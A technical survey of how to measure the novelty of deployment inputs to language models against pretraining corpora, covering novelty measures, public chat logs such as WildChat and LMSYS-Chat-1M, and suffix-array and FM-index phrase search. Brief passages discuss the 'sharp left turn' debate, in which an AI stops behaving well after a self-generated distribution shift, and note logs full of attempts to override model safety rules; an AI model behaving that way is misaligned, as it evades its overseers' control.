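# Measuring how novel deployment inputs are relative to web-scale pretraining corpora

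## What it means for an input to be new to a language model

A language model is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, and then release it to users, who send it their own text. The novelty of an input is how much the user's text differs from the training text. Novelty is hard to measure because the training text runs to trillions of words, the developer often keeps it secret, and researchers disagree about which differences should count.

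Language models process text as tokens. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes tokens from words, defining a token as a subword produced by a program called a tokenizer. A common word such as "error" may be a single token, while a rarer one such as "limerick" may be split into two or three. The Dolma corpus has 2.3 trillion words and 3.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.3 tokens per word.

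Pretraining is usually by far the largest stage of a language model's training. The model processes passages of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each next token better. This text is the pretraining corpus. Deployment begins when people start using the finished model. Deployment inputs are everything the model then receives, including the user's prompt, attached documents, web pages the model opens and results from software tools.

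### The stages of training

Language models go through further training stages between pretraining and deployment, each with its own text. The Olmo 3 models are a useful example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training adds 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. Another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the size of the model, train it to handle long documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It learns to imitate example answers and to favor the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers, often ones that a program can check.

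Post-training uses much less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than one percent of pretraining. Mid-training can be much larger than post-training. For another open model, the same paper lists 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of mid-training (including long documents) and 37.5 billion of post-training, so a search of that model's pretraining corpus alone would miss more than a quarter of its training text.

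The omission matters because text from later training stages often looks more like what users send. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in their mid-training mix, so a prompt unlike anything on the web may closely resemble examples in that mix. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls an input out-of-distribution with respect to a particular stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance because its probability falls below a chosen threshold. Its example is a coding instruction in a format that may be common in the pretraining data but rare among the instruction examples used in post-training. If the model fails on such an input, the problem is in following the instruction, and more programming knowledge would not fix it. *State-of-the-art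 generalisation research in NLP* (2022) had already classified experiments in a similar way, by which bodies of data differ, such as pretraining and test data or pretraining and fine-tuning data.

### Lexical, semantic and task-level novelty

An input is new only relative to a particular corpus and measure of closeness, and changing either can change whether it counts as new. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and then introduced single typos into a varying share of the words. They expected the original stories to contain no typos, so they could treat the misspellings as wholly new to that model. The same misspellings would not be new to a model trained on Reddit.

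Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* that novelty has no single, clear definition. They studied text that models wrote, but their distinction between wording and meaning also applies to text that models receive.

Lexical novelty means that the wording does not occur in the corpus. Researchers usually test for it with n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens, and count what share of a text's n-grams the corpus lacks. Semantic novelty means that nothing in the corpus says nearly the same thing, whatever the wording. Davydov and colleagues express it as the distance to the nearest neighbor:

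$$\min_{d \in C}\left(1 - \cos(\phi(x), \phi(d))\right)$$

Here C is the corpus, d is a document in it, and x is the text under test. The function φ produces an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a result near 0 means that the corpus contains something very close in meaning. Novelty on this measure is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no answer requires a cutoff. The lexical and semantic measures also disagree more as texts get longer. A long paraphrase shares almost no long n-grams with its original, so a phrase search would classify it as new even though its content is the same.

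Task-level novelty means that the corpus contains no example of the operation or problem type the input calls for. This is the hardest kind of novelty to define precisely.

Suppose a user writes, "Write a limerick about my colleague Dagny Okafor, who sorted one column of the travel budget and left the others where they were." The opening words, "write a limerick about", surely occur in any web-scale corpus. A run of words that includes the colleague's name or the sorted column almost certainly does not, so the prompt is lexically new when measured with n-grams of six or seven words or longer. Its meaning is partly new. Many help forum posts describe scrambling a spreadsheet this way, and there are plenty of comic verses about office life, but this mishap and this person are private. The task is familiar because the web has thousands of limericks, along with instructions for writing them.

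Now suppose the user writes: "Put the words of this sentence in order of how many other words in it they rhyme with, then give me every third one." Every word is common, and so are most of the three- and four-word sequences. An embedding would probably place the prompt near pages about rhymes and word games. But probably no one has ever published a worked example of this operation. A phrase search with short n-grams would rank this prompt as the more ordinary of the two, even though a model seems more likely to get it wrong.

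Whether a task counts as new depends on how broadly tasks are defined. Finding rhymes, sorting a list and taking every third item are each familiar, and someone who counts "follow several steps in order" as one task will find nothing new in a prompt that combines them. Guessing what a corpus contains is also risky. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier as one that "may be unlikely in the training data" and so may cause errors. The example is a little odd because the riddle is old and circulates in many versions, but only a search of the training data could show how common it is there.

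None of the three kinds captures whether the model has the information needed to answer. "Who won last night?" has familiar wording, meaning and task, but the answer postdates any training text. Wang and colleagues use a separate category for inputs whose correct answer needs information that is not in the model's parameters, including questions about private documents. A low novelty score for a question is therefore not evidence that the model has the answer.

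### Distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers usually discuss these matters as distribution shift, which is a difference between how often each kind of text appears in training and how often it appears in use. Distribution shift overlaps with novelty but is not the same. Nearly every long paragraph in tomorrow's newspapers will be lexically new, even though news writing is common in the training text. Conversely, a tax adviser's clients might send only questions that the corpus already contains, but in proportions very different from those of the web.

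The textbook account of a new input assumes that one knows the training distribution and can identify what falls outside it. That is easy for a classifier of dog photographs, but *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) says the boundary has become blurry for models trained on the whole web. Vision research ran into the same problem. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) noted that recent image models score near the ceiling on older tests of robustness to distorted pictures, and that nobody could tell whether the models had learned to cope with unfamiliar distortions or had seen those distortions in training. They designed six new types of distortion to be unlike anything even in web-scale collections. These were hard for current models, though the best of them matched or beat the best human observers. So it is still possible, at least with images, to construct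 inputs that are new to such a model, but the model may still handle them well.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly argues that language models may look robust on a benchmark that resembles their pretraining data and still fail when the goals, the form of interaction or the hidden assumptions change. Part of such a change may not be visible in the prompt. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides shifts into observable and unobservable components and argues that standard corrections deal only with the observable one. By the same reasoning, a novelty score computed from a prompt's words will miss whatever the words do not reveal, such as how the user plans to use the answer.

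### Open and closed corpora

Comparing an input with a corpus directly requires access to the corpus, and several are open. Soldaini and colleagues report 175 billion tokens for C4, a collection of web text, and 387 billion for the Pile, a mixture of many sources. Their own corpus, Dolma, has three trillion, about four-fifths of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2007. DCLM (DataComp for Language Models) is another large open corpus drawn from Common Crawl. The Olmo 3 release includes a pretraining mix of about six trillion tokens, the larger pool from which the team selected it, and the data for every later training stage.

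None of these corpora is a copy of the web. Dolma's builders removed 84 percent of their Common Crawl material in an initial round of language filtering and deduplication, before filtering for quality or toxicity. They kept only pages that a classifier judged to be English, so even an ordinary prompt in Finnish would look almost entirely new compared with Dolma. Because of repetition, a corpus can also contain much less variety than its token count suggests. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found that more than 60 percent of the documents in the Pile are duplicates, as are about half of those in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's Llama. Deliberate oversampling by the Pile's builders helps explain its share of duplicates.

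Frontier laboratories do not release their pretraining corpora. Soldaini and colleagues reported in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their training data, not even its size. Downloading a model does not help much either, because the makers of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen published the parameters but withheld the data. Wang and colleagues, writing in 2026, still describe pretraining data as frequently "partially observable", meaning that outsiders have only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, or unobservable, meaning that they have no sample.

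Researchers studying these models therefore either use an open corpus as a proxy for the closed one or infer familiarity from the model's behavior. An open corpus gives better evidence that a model has seen a passage than that it hasn't. If a passage occurs all over Dolma, other developers who crawl the same web have probably collected it too, but a passage missing from Dolma might still be in a licensed archive, a later crawl or a post-training set.

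### Why researchers measure novelty

One reason to measure how new an input is to a model is to interpret scores on benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models. A high score means less if the questions were in the training data, a problem called contamination. Elazar and colleagues found widely used tests, including the Winograd Schema Challenge and parts of GLUE and SuperGLUE, in corpora that developers train on. According to Ettinger and colleagues, contaminated mid-training data can also make meaningless rewards seem to improve a model as much as correct ones. Another reason is to help users decide which answers to check. Lin and colleagues describe current models as brittle on data that differs from their training data, so it would help users if a measurement could flag such inputs in advance. The measurements also bear on a dispute about whether deployed AI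 meets conditions unlike those of its training, and how much that matters for safety.

Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, comes close to the view that little is new to a language model, at least in programming. In remarks reproduced in *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, he describes coding as a kind of style transfer, in which the model interpolates between parts of its training data and writes the result in the syntax of the target language. On this view, a request for code may be worded in a new way and still fall between things the model has already processed. Howard means this as a limitation of the models and distinguishes coding from the wider work of software engineering, so the claim probably does not apply to everything people ask.

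Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, expects a shift with serious consequences to come from an AI's own thinking. Humans learned to generate ideas, judge which ones hold together and build on those. The resulting knowledge and options, from birth control to video games, were a "massive self-generated distribution shift" away from the world in which human drives evolved. An AI that worked the same way would keep changing its own ideas and options, and it might stop behaving well as they changed.

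Quintin Pope rejects the evolutionary comparison. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues that each person learns afresh from the surroundings they are born into, so humans were not trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. Comparing ancestral humans with modern ones therefore means comparing two separately trained systems, whereas deployment gives one trained system new inputs. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope adds that two separately trained systems will usually differ more than one system does across two settings, which makes the analogy too pessimistic. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it leaves open how far deployment inputs depart from the training data.

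Byrnes concedes in a comment on the same essay that the arguments over these future shifts are untested, and that observing today's models cannot resolve them. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that better models would not remove one obstacle to testing, which is that developers cannot safely give an AI a real chance to cause a catastrophe just to find out whether it declines.

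## Conversation logs as a sample of what users send

Measuring how novel deployment inputs are to a model requires a sample of real inputs. AI companies hold most of these and rarely publish them, so studies usually rely on public logs of real conversations between users and a model. The main logs come from researchers who offered free chatbots in return for permission to publish what people typed.

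### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations from April to August 2023, collected on a free website where visitors could talk to one of 25 language models or compare two side by side. The conversations came from about 210,000 IP addresses and were in more than 150 languages. Users did not have to register, and they consented to publication by accepting the terms of use. The average prompt was 69.5 tokens long. Almost half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B because it was the site's default. That matters little for a study of opening prompts, which users write before they see any answer, but follow-up messages depend on the model's replies.

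The Allen Institute for AI collects WildChat from free chatbots that it put on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's models, at first GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and visitors needed no OpenAI account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reports that visitors had to consent twice, the second time in a pop-up stating that their data might be published or shared. The first release covers April 2023 to May 2024 and has about a million conversations, roughly half of them in English. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, continues to the end of July 2025, and its license permits reuse with attribution.

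"WildChat" can refer to several different samples. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) counts 4,743,336 conversations in the full version of the larger release. The standard version omits about a third of these because automatic filters flagged them as toxic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) starts from the remaining 3,199,860 and finds that 758,979 of the distinct conversations were already in the first release, so pooling the two releases without removing duplicates counts those conversations twice.

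Privacy measures also change what a novelty test can find. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations containing personal information, and WildChat used automatic procedures to anonymize names and email addresses. Such details are often what makes a prompt's wording new. Without the name Dagny Okafor, the limerick request in the previous section would look more ordinary in a phrase search. Consent may have a similar effect, since people who know their text may become public probably paste in fewer confidential documents. Some users shared sensitive information in WildChat anyway, and later researchers found details that the automatic procedures had missed.

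### What the companies publish

Companies hold far more conversations and release much less about them. OpenAI has published a study of how people use ChatGPT. Anthropic has Clio, a system for summarizing Claude conversations while protecting users' privacy, and the Economic Index, which sorts conversations by the kind of work they involve. Microsoft has published several analyses of its Copilot chatbot. These studies report what share of conversations falls into each category. Researchers can't use those shares to check whether a prompt's wording occurs in a corpus, but the shares help them judge how unusual the public logs are.

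Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) made that comparison for Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They randomly sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from the English-language version between April and September 2024, for a total of 175,061. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned each conversation one of nine purposes and one of thirty subject areas. They classified WildChat conversations from before September 2024 the same way. The table shows the percentage of conversations with each purpose at the start and end of each period.

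| Purpose | Copilot, April 2024 | Copilot, September 2024 | WildChat, start (2023) | WildChat, end (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4 | 49.2 | 32.2 | 16.6 |
| Gathering information for a task | 12.7 | 19.2 | 22.7 | 11.3 |
| Generating text | 6.1 | 11.6 | 22.8 | 55.3 |
| Reaching a website | 5.3 | 1.7 | almost none | almost none |

The differences affect novelty scores. A Copilot user who wants to reach a website may type only "gmail", which is too short to contain a 7-gram. A request for a story can run to hundreds of words, so it has many chances to include a phrase that no one has published. An average lexical novelty score from WildChat would therefore probably be too high for Copilot, even if users worded each kind of request the same way on both services.

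Subject matter differs as well. Among people who used each service on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5 percent of conversations in WildChat and 5.1 percent in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6 and 3.5 percent. Travel was more common in Copilot, at 3.2 percent compared with 0.6 percent in WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson summarize such differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. When they compared the purposes of conversations, WildChat's divergence was 0.34 from occasional Copilot users and 0.26 from the most active ones. They conclude that WildChat overrepresents "power users", the people who use a chatbot most.

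Copilot is hardly a neutral standard, though, because it was attached to a search engine, which presumably explains some of the lookups, and the sample covers only 2024. Its usage also changed quickly, so a sample that represented it well in April was somewhat out of date by September. Fact lookups fell by 13 percentage points in six months, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users, while individual users kept most of their habits.

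The categories themselves are uncertain. In earlier work with nearly identical instructions, GPT-4's purpose labels agreed with human annotators' labels at a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Definitions matter even more. In the comparison with Copilot, the "adult" subject area accounted for only 0.4 percent of conversations among occasional WildChat users, while Gupta and colleagues classified 10 percent of the English conversations in the first release as sexually explicit. Part of the gap exists because Gupta and colleagues included conversations flagged as toxic. Another part probably comes from erotic stories, which a classifier restricted to one label might file under creative writing.

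Gupta and colleagues raise a related complaint about the company reports. Recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic use, although journalists and researchers have documented plenty of it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may count it under a broader category, but outsiders cannot check.

Company data could still help correct a novelty estimate. A researcher could measure novelty separately for each purpose in a public log, then weight the results by each purpose's share of Copilot use. This would remove the error caused by the log's different mix of purposes, but not any error that arises because factual questions typed on Hugging Face differ from those typed into Bing.

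### Heavy users and unusual users

Zheng and colleagues say that most visitors to their website were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the 777,453 English conversations in that log as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. It finds that adversarial and explicit prompts are concentrated early on. An automatic moderation tool flagged about five percent of all conversations in the log, and Zheng and colleagues expect the true share of harmful content to be higher. Prompts written to trick or test a model may well be worded more strangely than prompts from people who just want an answer.

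WildChat attracted different users from LMSYS-Chat-1M. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for browsing both logs, notes more creative writing in WildChat and a distinct cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's chatbots were free, needed no login and lacked the usual limits on use. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people with less money, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people seeking explicit content might therefore have chosen them over ChatGPT.

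A small number of these users account for much of the log. Gupta and colleagues had a language model classify 573,453 English conversations and found requests for fiction in 34 percent of them. Two percent of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80 percent of those conversations. When they kept only one conversation per user, fiction fell to 7.1 percent of the sample. The 34 percent figure describes the traffic, while the 7.1 percent figure is closer to describing the users. The count of users is approximate because WildChat identifies them only by scrambled internet addresses, and one person may use several.

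Heavy users also repeat themselves. One revised a story about a time-traveling news editor named Meredith Lexington in more than 30 conversations, changing the heroine's school, adding a murderer and asking for more dialogue. To look for this behavior systematically, Deshmukh and colleagues collected 275,635 story prompts of at least 20 words and grouped those whose openings shared enough three-word sequences. About a quarter of the prompts matched no other. The remaining 207,364 fell into 22,999 groups, averaging nine versions each. Most revised prompts were in a different conversation from the earlier version, so taking one prompt from each conversation would not remove the repetition.

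In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied the opening prompts of 139,535 WildChat sessions by 7,955 users, separating the task from the words used to ask for it. Users tended to settle on their own ways of phrasing requests within a few sessions and then reuse them across different tasks. A thousand prompts from ten people therefore contain much less independent evidence about how users write than a thousand prompts from a thousand people. A margin of error calculated as if every prompt were independent will be too narrow.

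### Templates and automated traffic

Some repetition comes from templates, which are fixed wording with a small part that people or programs fill in. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) counted 7-grams in the opening prompts of 478,498 English conversations from the first WildChat release and inspected the most frequent ones by hand. One template occurred in 81,196 conversations, or 17 percent. Removing it and other near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations. The template may be the one that asks for image descriptions for Midjourney, an image generator, since *WildVis* finds a cluster of such requests in WildChat.

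The larger release has much more of this. Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations share exactly the same first 500 characters. By that definition, conversations from 774 templates make up 39 percent of the standard version of WildChat-4.8M. The most common template, with 200,698 conversations, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. Others are instructions to translate recipes into French, label names in financial text or decide whether a passage is a job advertisement. Most of these arrived in bursts after September 2024. Programs probably sent them, using the free chatbot instead of OpenAI's paid API.

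Suh and colleagues used a broader rule, dropping every conversation whose first user message contained any 7-gram that occurred more than 100 times in the log. The rule cut the English conversations that were new in the larger release by 76 percent, from 1,016,665 to 247,830. It cut the first release by 36 percent, from 474,405 to 301,396. Naous and colleagues had removed only 20 percent of nearly the same conversations after checking templates by hand.

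The broad rule probably removes some ordinary prompts along with the templates. A seven-word opening such as "can you write me a story about" could easily occur more than 100 times without anyone copying it. Many phrases that are common in a log will also be common on the web, so the filter tends to discard prompts with familiar wording and keep unusual ones. An average novelty score for the 247,830 that remain would probably overstate how new ordinary prompts are. The 500-character rule instead misses short templates and any template whose variable part comes near the beginning.

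### How repetition changes an average

The effect on an average novelty score is simple to work out. Let w be the share of conversations that come from templates, t the average novelty of those conversations, and m the average novelty of the rest. The average per conversation is then

$$\bar{s} = (1-w)\,m + w\,t = m + w\,(t-m)$$

so templates shift the result by w(t − m). For a score between 0 and 1, the template that Naous and colleagues found, with w = 0.17, could move the average by at most 0.17. The 76 percent that Suh and colleagues removed could change it almost completely.

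Suppose the surviving 247,830 prompts have an average n-novelty of 0.60, meaning that 60 percent of their n-grams do not occur in the corpus. If the removed conversations use wording common online and score 0.10, the average over all conversations is 0.22. If their wording comes from private instructions and they score 0.90, the average is 0.83. Now suppose the removed conversations come from a few hundred templates and each template counts only once. The average then stays at about 0.60 in both cases, because the templates are a tiny fraction of the items being averaged. These scores are invented, but the weights come from the actual log.

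The average per conversation reflects how often the model receives unfamiliar text, which an engineer who runs the service might want to know. The average per distinct prompt is more useful for studying the variety of things people ask. For claims about typical users, an average that gives each person equal weight is better than either. The drop in the share of fiction from 34 to 7.1 percent suggests how large the correction from equal weighting can be.

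"Distinct" also needs a definition. Suh and colleagues first removed exact copies from the larger release, which eliminated only about 10 percent of its conversations. Exact matching counts nearly all templated prompts as separate because a new recipe or job advertisement makes each one slightly different, and it does the same with the revised stories about Meredith Lexington. Grouping near-duplicates, as Deshmukh and colleagues did, comes closer to what most people would mean by a distinct prompt, although the number of groups depends on how much overlap the researcher requires.

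### Logs that become training data

Once researchers publish a log, developers can train models on it. In the paper introducing their log, Zheng and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 on subsets of 45,000 and 39,000 conversations. In *WildChat-50M*, Feuer and Hegde added responses from more than 50 open models to WildChat so that others could study the use of those responses in post-training. The Allen Institute for AI used WildChat prompts to post-train its OLMo 2 models. Suh and colleagues trained a model to imitate WildChat users and then trained assistants in conversation with it, so the log can influence an assistant that never processes the original prompts.

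Published conversation logs can become training data, which makes it harder to interpret a comparison between a log and a pretraining corpus. The comparison can overstate novelty, since a WildChat prompt may have no match in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus and still have been part of that model's post-training. It can also understate novelty. If a later web crawl picks up the published log, the log's prompts will match the new corpus exactly, while a similar prompt that a user has just typed will not.

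Training a language model on one chat log can make other people's prompts much more predictable to it. Naous and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. They tested the base version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters on opening and follow-up messages from WildChat users whose conversations they had held out of training. Its perplexity was 98.29 before training on other WildChat users' messages and 5.60 afterward. Some of this drop comes from learning what a user's turn in a chat looks like, because the assistant version of the same model, which Naous and colleagues had not trained on WildChat, already scored 26.19. The gain also carried over to PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, where perplexity fell from 89.98 to 14.92.

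Training data also enters the logs in other ways. Zheng and colleagues warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from the benchmarks MMLU and MT-Bench, presumably because visitors pasted them in to test the models. Two of the ten most common templates in WildChat-4.8M ask for synthetic examples of reasoning or for question-and-answer pairs with step-by-step explanations. Together, these two templates account for about 65,000 conversations, and the people who sent them were probably producing training data for other models.

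The obvious precaution is to use conversations that took place after the model's developers finished collecting its training data. But these conversations will mention events and products too recent to be in the corpus, so part of their novelty will be due to the date alone. In WildChat, the most recent conversations are also the most affected by automated traffic.

### Long prompts and the text that agents read

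Prompt lengths in the logs vary widely. About a third of the English prompts in the full version of WildChat-4.8M have fewer than 20 words, according to Deshmukh and colleagues' counts. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports prompts of up to 700,000 characters, which is more than 100,000 words. Most of the longest were attempts to override a model's safety rules, or requests with large blocks of pasted code or text. Kim, Wu and colleagues started with 2.3 million unique English prompts and kept 1.7 million after removing those longer than 7,000 characters and those that began with known phrases for overriding safety rules.

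Studies often discard long prompts in this way, for good practical reasons. To map the topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues left out every prompt of more than 1,536 characters. But attached and pasted documents are a large part of what makes deployment inputs different from web text, and a length limit removes them first. Researchers who include them must also decide how to weight them. One prompt of 700,000 characters contains about as much text as 2,000 average prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, so it would strongly affect a per-token average but barely change a per-prompt average.

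In an agent, a model carries out a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, searching the web or sending email. The user may type only a sentence, and most of what the model reads comes from code repositories, web pages, messages and tool results. Public chat logs contain very little of this material because they record what people typed or pasted into a chat box. The automated templates in WildChat come closest, since they combine fixed instructions with text from elsewhere, but each usually involves a single request and no tools.

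Suh and colleagues describe one sign of the gap. They considered using their model that imitates WildChat users in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents that use tools. The model playing the customer in τ-bench receives a description of available actions and tools that is thousands of tokens long. Their model, trained only on ordinary chats, struggles to follow instructions of that length.

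How novel an agent's inputs are will depend heavily on where it works. Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing date test" and the agent then reads 20,000 tokens of source code and error messages. The request is well under a thousandth of the input. If the project is a popular open-source library, a web-scale corpus may contain much of the code word for word. A company's private code will mostly be absent, except for boilerplate and code copied from public projects. Error messages contain many timestamps and file names that break up long matches, so a phrase search could classify a message as new even though thousands of forum posts discuss the same error.

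Many agents also read the same text repeatedly, because their software resends the entire task history to the model at every step. A file that an agent opens early in a 40-step task can therefore be part of more than 30 inputs. A novelty average over all inputs would count the file each time, just as a per-conversation average counts the Zexy template 200,698 times.

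## How to search a trillion-token corpus for an exact phrase

The most direct test of lexical novelty is to search the pretraining corpus for the input's wording. Reading the whole corpus for every phrase would be far too slow, so search tools first build an index, a data structure that lets them find a phrase without scanning all the text. An index can take days to build, but every later search can reuse it.

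### Why a table of all n-grams is infeasible

The simplest index is a table of every n-gram in the corpus, with its count. This works for single words and pairs, but the table grows quickly with n because long runs of tokens rarely repeat. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) puts the size of a 5-gram table for a 1.4-trillion-token corpus at 28 terabytes. A 5-gram table also can't give the counts of longer phrases.

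A single table of n-grams of every length would be too large to be practical. A document of k tokens contains about k²/2 n-grams, or runs of consecutive tokens, so a corpus of N tokens in D documents contains at least N²/2D n-grams. Liu, Min and colleagues' corpus had 5 trillion tokens in 6 billion documents, and therefore at least 2 quadrillion n-grams. At one byte each, the table would take up at least 2,000 terabytes.

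One compromise is to accept some errors. WIMBD, the toolkit Elazar and colleagues built for *What's In My Big Data?*, converts each 10-gram into a number from a limited range and stores counts under those numbers. Different 10-grams sometimes get the same number and share a count, so a phrase can appear to be in the corpus when it isn't. A larger table makes such collisions rarer. For searches, WIMBD uses the commercial engine Elasticsearch, which keeps a list of the documents that contain each word. To find a phrase, the engine has to combine the lists for its words and check the word order, and the lists for common words are enormous.

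### Suffix arrays

A suffix array makes it possible to count phrases of any length without storing a table of them. A suffix is the part of a text that runs from some position to the end. The text "aabaca" has six suffixes, one for each starting position, counting from 0. This table lists them in alphabetical order:

| Rank | Suffix | Starting position | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 5 | c |
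| 2 | aabaca | 0 | none |
| 3 | abaca | 1 | a |
| 4 | aca | 3 | b |
| 5 | baca | 2 | a |
| 6 | ca | 4 | a |

The suffix array is the column of starting positions: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. Wherever a phrase occurs in the text, a suffix begins with it, and alphabetical order puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. The suffixes that begin with "a" occupy ranks 1 to 4, so "a" occurs four times. Only the suffix at rank 3 begins with "ab", so "ab" occurs once. A suffix beginning with "ad" would fall between ranks 4 and 5, but there is none, so "ad" does not occur.

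The program stores only the text and the starting positions, because it can read any suffix by going to its position in the text. It finds the edges of a block by binary search. It compares the phrase with the suffix in the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. For a corpus of a trillion tokens this takes about 40 steps, and doubling the corpus adds one more. The time per query grows in proportion to the length of the phrase, L, plus the logarithm of the corpus length, N, which is written O(L + log N).

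Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu, Min and colleagues built, does this with tokens instead of letters. It stores each token as a two-byte number and each starting position in five bytes, or seven bytes per token in total. For RedPajama, with 1.4 trillion tokens, the index takes about 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors built the suffix array in about 48 hours. The program counted phrases in an average of 20 milliseconds or less, whether they were two tokens long or a thousand. Length makes little difference because the program spends most of that time waiting for the disk, and a single read brings in 4 kilobytes, or about 2,000 tokens.

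Building the array requires holding the text in working memory, so the team split large corpora into shards and indexed each one separately. The program searches all the shards and adds up the counts. It can also subtract the counts for a subset of the corpus, for instance to find how often a phrase would occur if a developer removed one source.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) speeds up the search by reducing disk reads. It keeps a thinned-out copy of the sorted list in memory, which narrows the search enough that one disk read completes it. On FineWeb-Edu, an English web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95 percent of its exact searches finished within 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11.05 milliseconds for infini-gram. Its index is larger, at 21.6 terabytes including the text, while infini-gram's took 9.9 terabytes without the text. The maximum phrase length must also be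 fixed in advance, and the test queries had at most ten tokens. The method therefore suits measuring n-novelty at small n better than searching for long copied passages. It can also find phrases with similar words in place of the original ones.

### The FM-index

A suffix array takes up more space than the text it indexes. An FM-index can be smaller than the text and replaces it completely. It is common in genetics, where researchers use it to search long DNA sequences.

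The FM-index stores the last column of the table above, which lists the letter before each suffix, and searches for a phrase from its last letter to its first. To find "aba", it starts with the final "a" and finds the suffixes that begin with "a", at ranks 1 to 4. Only one of them has a "b" before it, so "ba" occurs once. The suffix that begins with "ba" is at rank 5, and the letter before it is "a", so "aba" also occurs once.

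The program gets from rank 4 to rank 5 by counting letters. Suffixes that begin with the same letter are sorted by what follows that letter, so the rows with "b" in the last column are in the same order as the rows whose suffixes begin with "b". The program can therefore compute the new rank without looking at the text, using the number of letters in the column that come before "b" in the alphabet and the number of copies of "b" above the current row.

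The last column also compresses well. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives frequent characters short codes and rare ones long codes, so an average character takes about 2.1 bits instead of 8. That makes the column about 0.26 times the size of the corpus. To locate a match and recover the text around it, the program also keeps every 32nd entry of the suffix array and every 64th entry of a reverse lookup table. With these, the index is 0.44 times the size of the corpus.

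Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text: the Pile, the 17-terabyte DCLM-baseline corpus and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025. The indexing took 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and they calculate that 75 such machines could have done it in 19 hours. The index takes up 20 terabytes. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026), where part of the team works, says that storing an Internet-size index built with previous methods would cost about $500,000 a month.

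*Koala* (Vu, He and colleagues, 2023) had already used this structure to index the public part of the training data for OPT, a Meta model, after removing near-duplicate documents. The indexes were about as large as the text. For example, the index for 345 gigabytes of Reddit posts took up 358 gigabytes. Removing the duplicates from Reddit took more than 100 times as long as indexing what remained.

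How much space an FM-index saves depends on what it is compared with. Xu and colleagues report that their index is 7 percent of the size of a standard suffix array, but that array has an entry for every byte. Infini-gram's array has only one entry per token, and a token usually covers several bytes. In the FineWeb-Edu test, infini-gram's index was about 1.5 times the size of the text, so an FM-index at 0.44 times the size of the text would be a little under a third as large.

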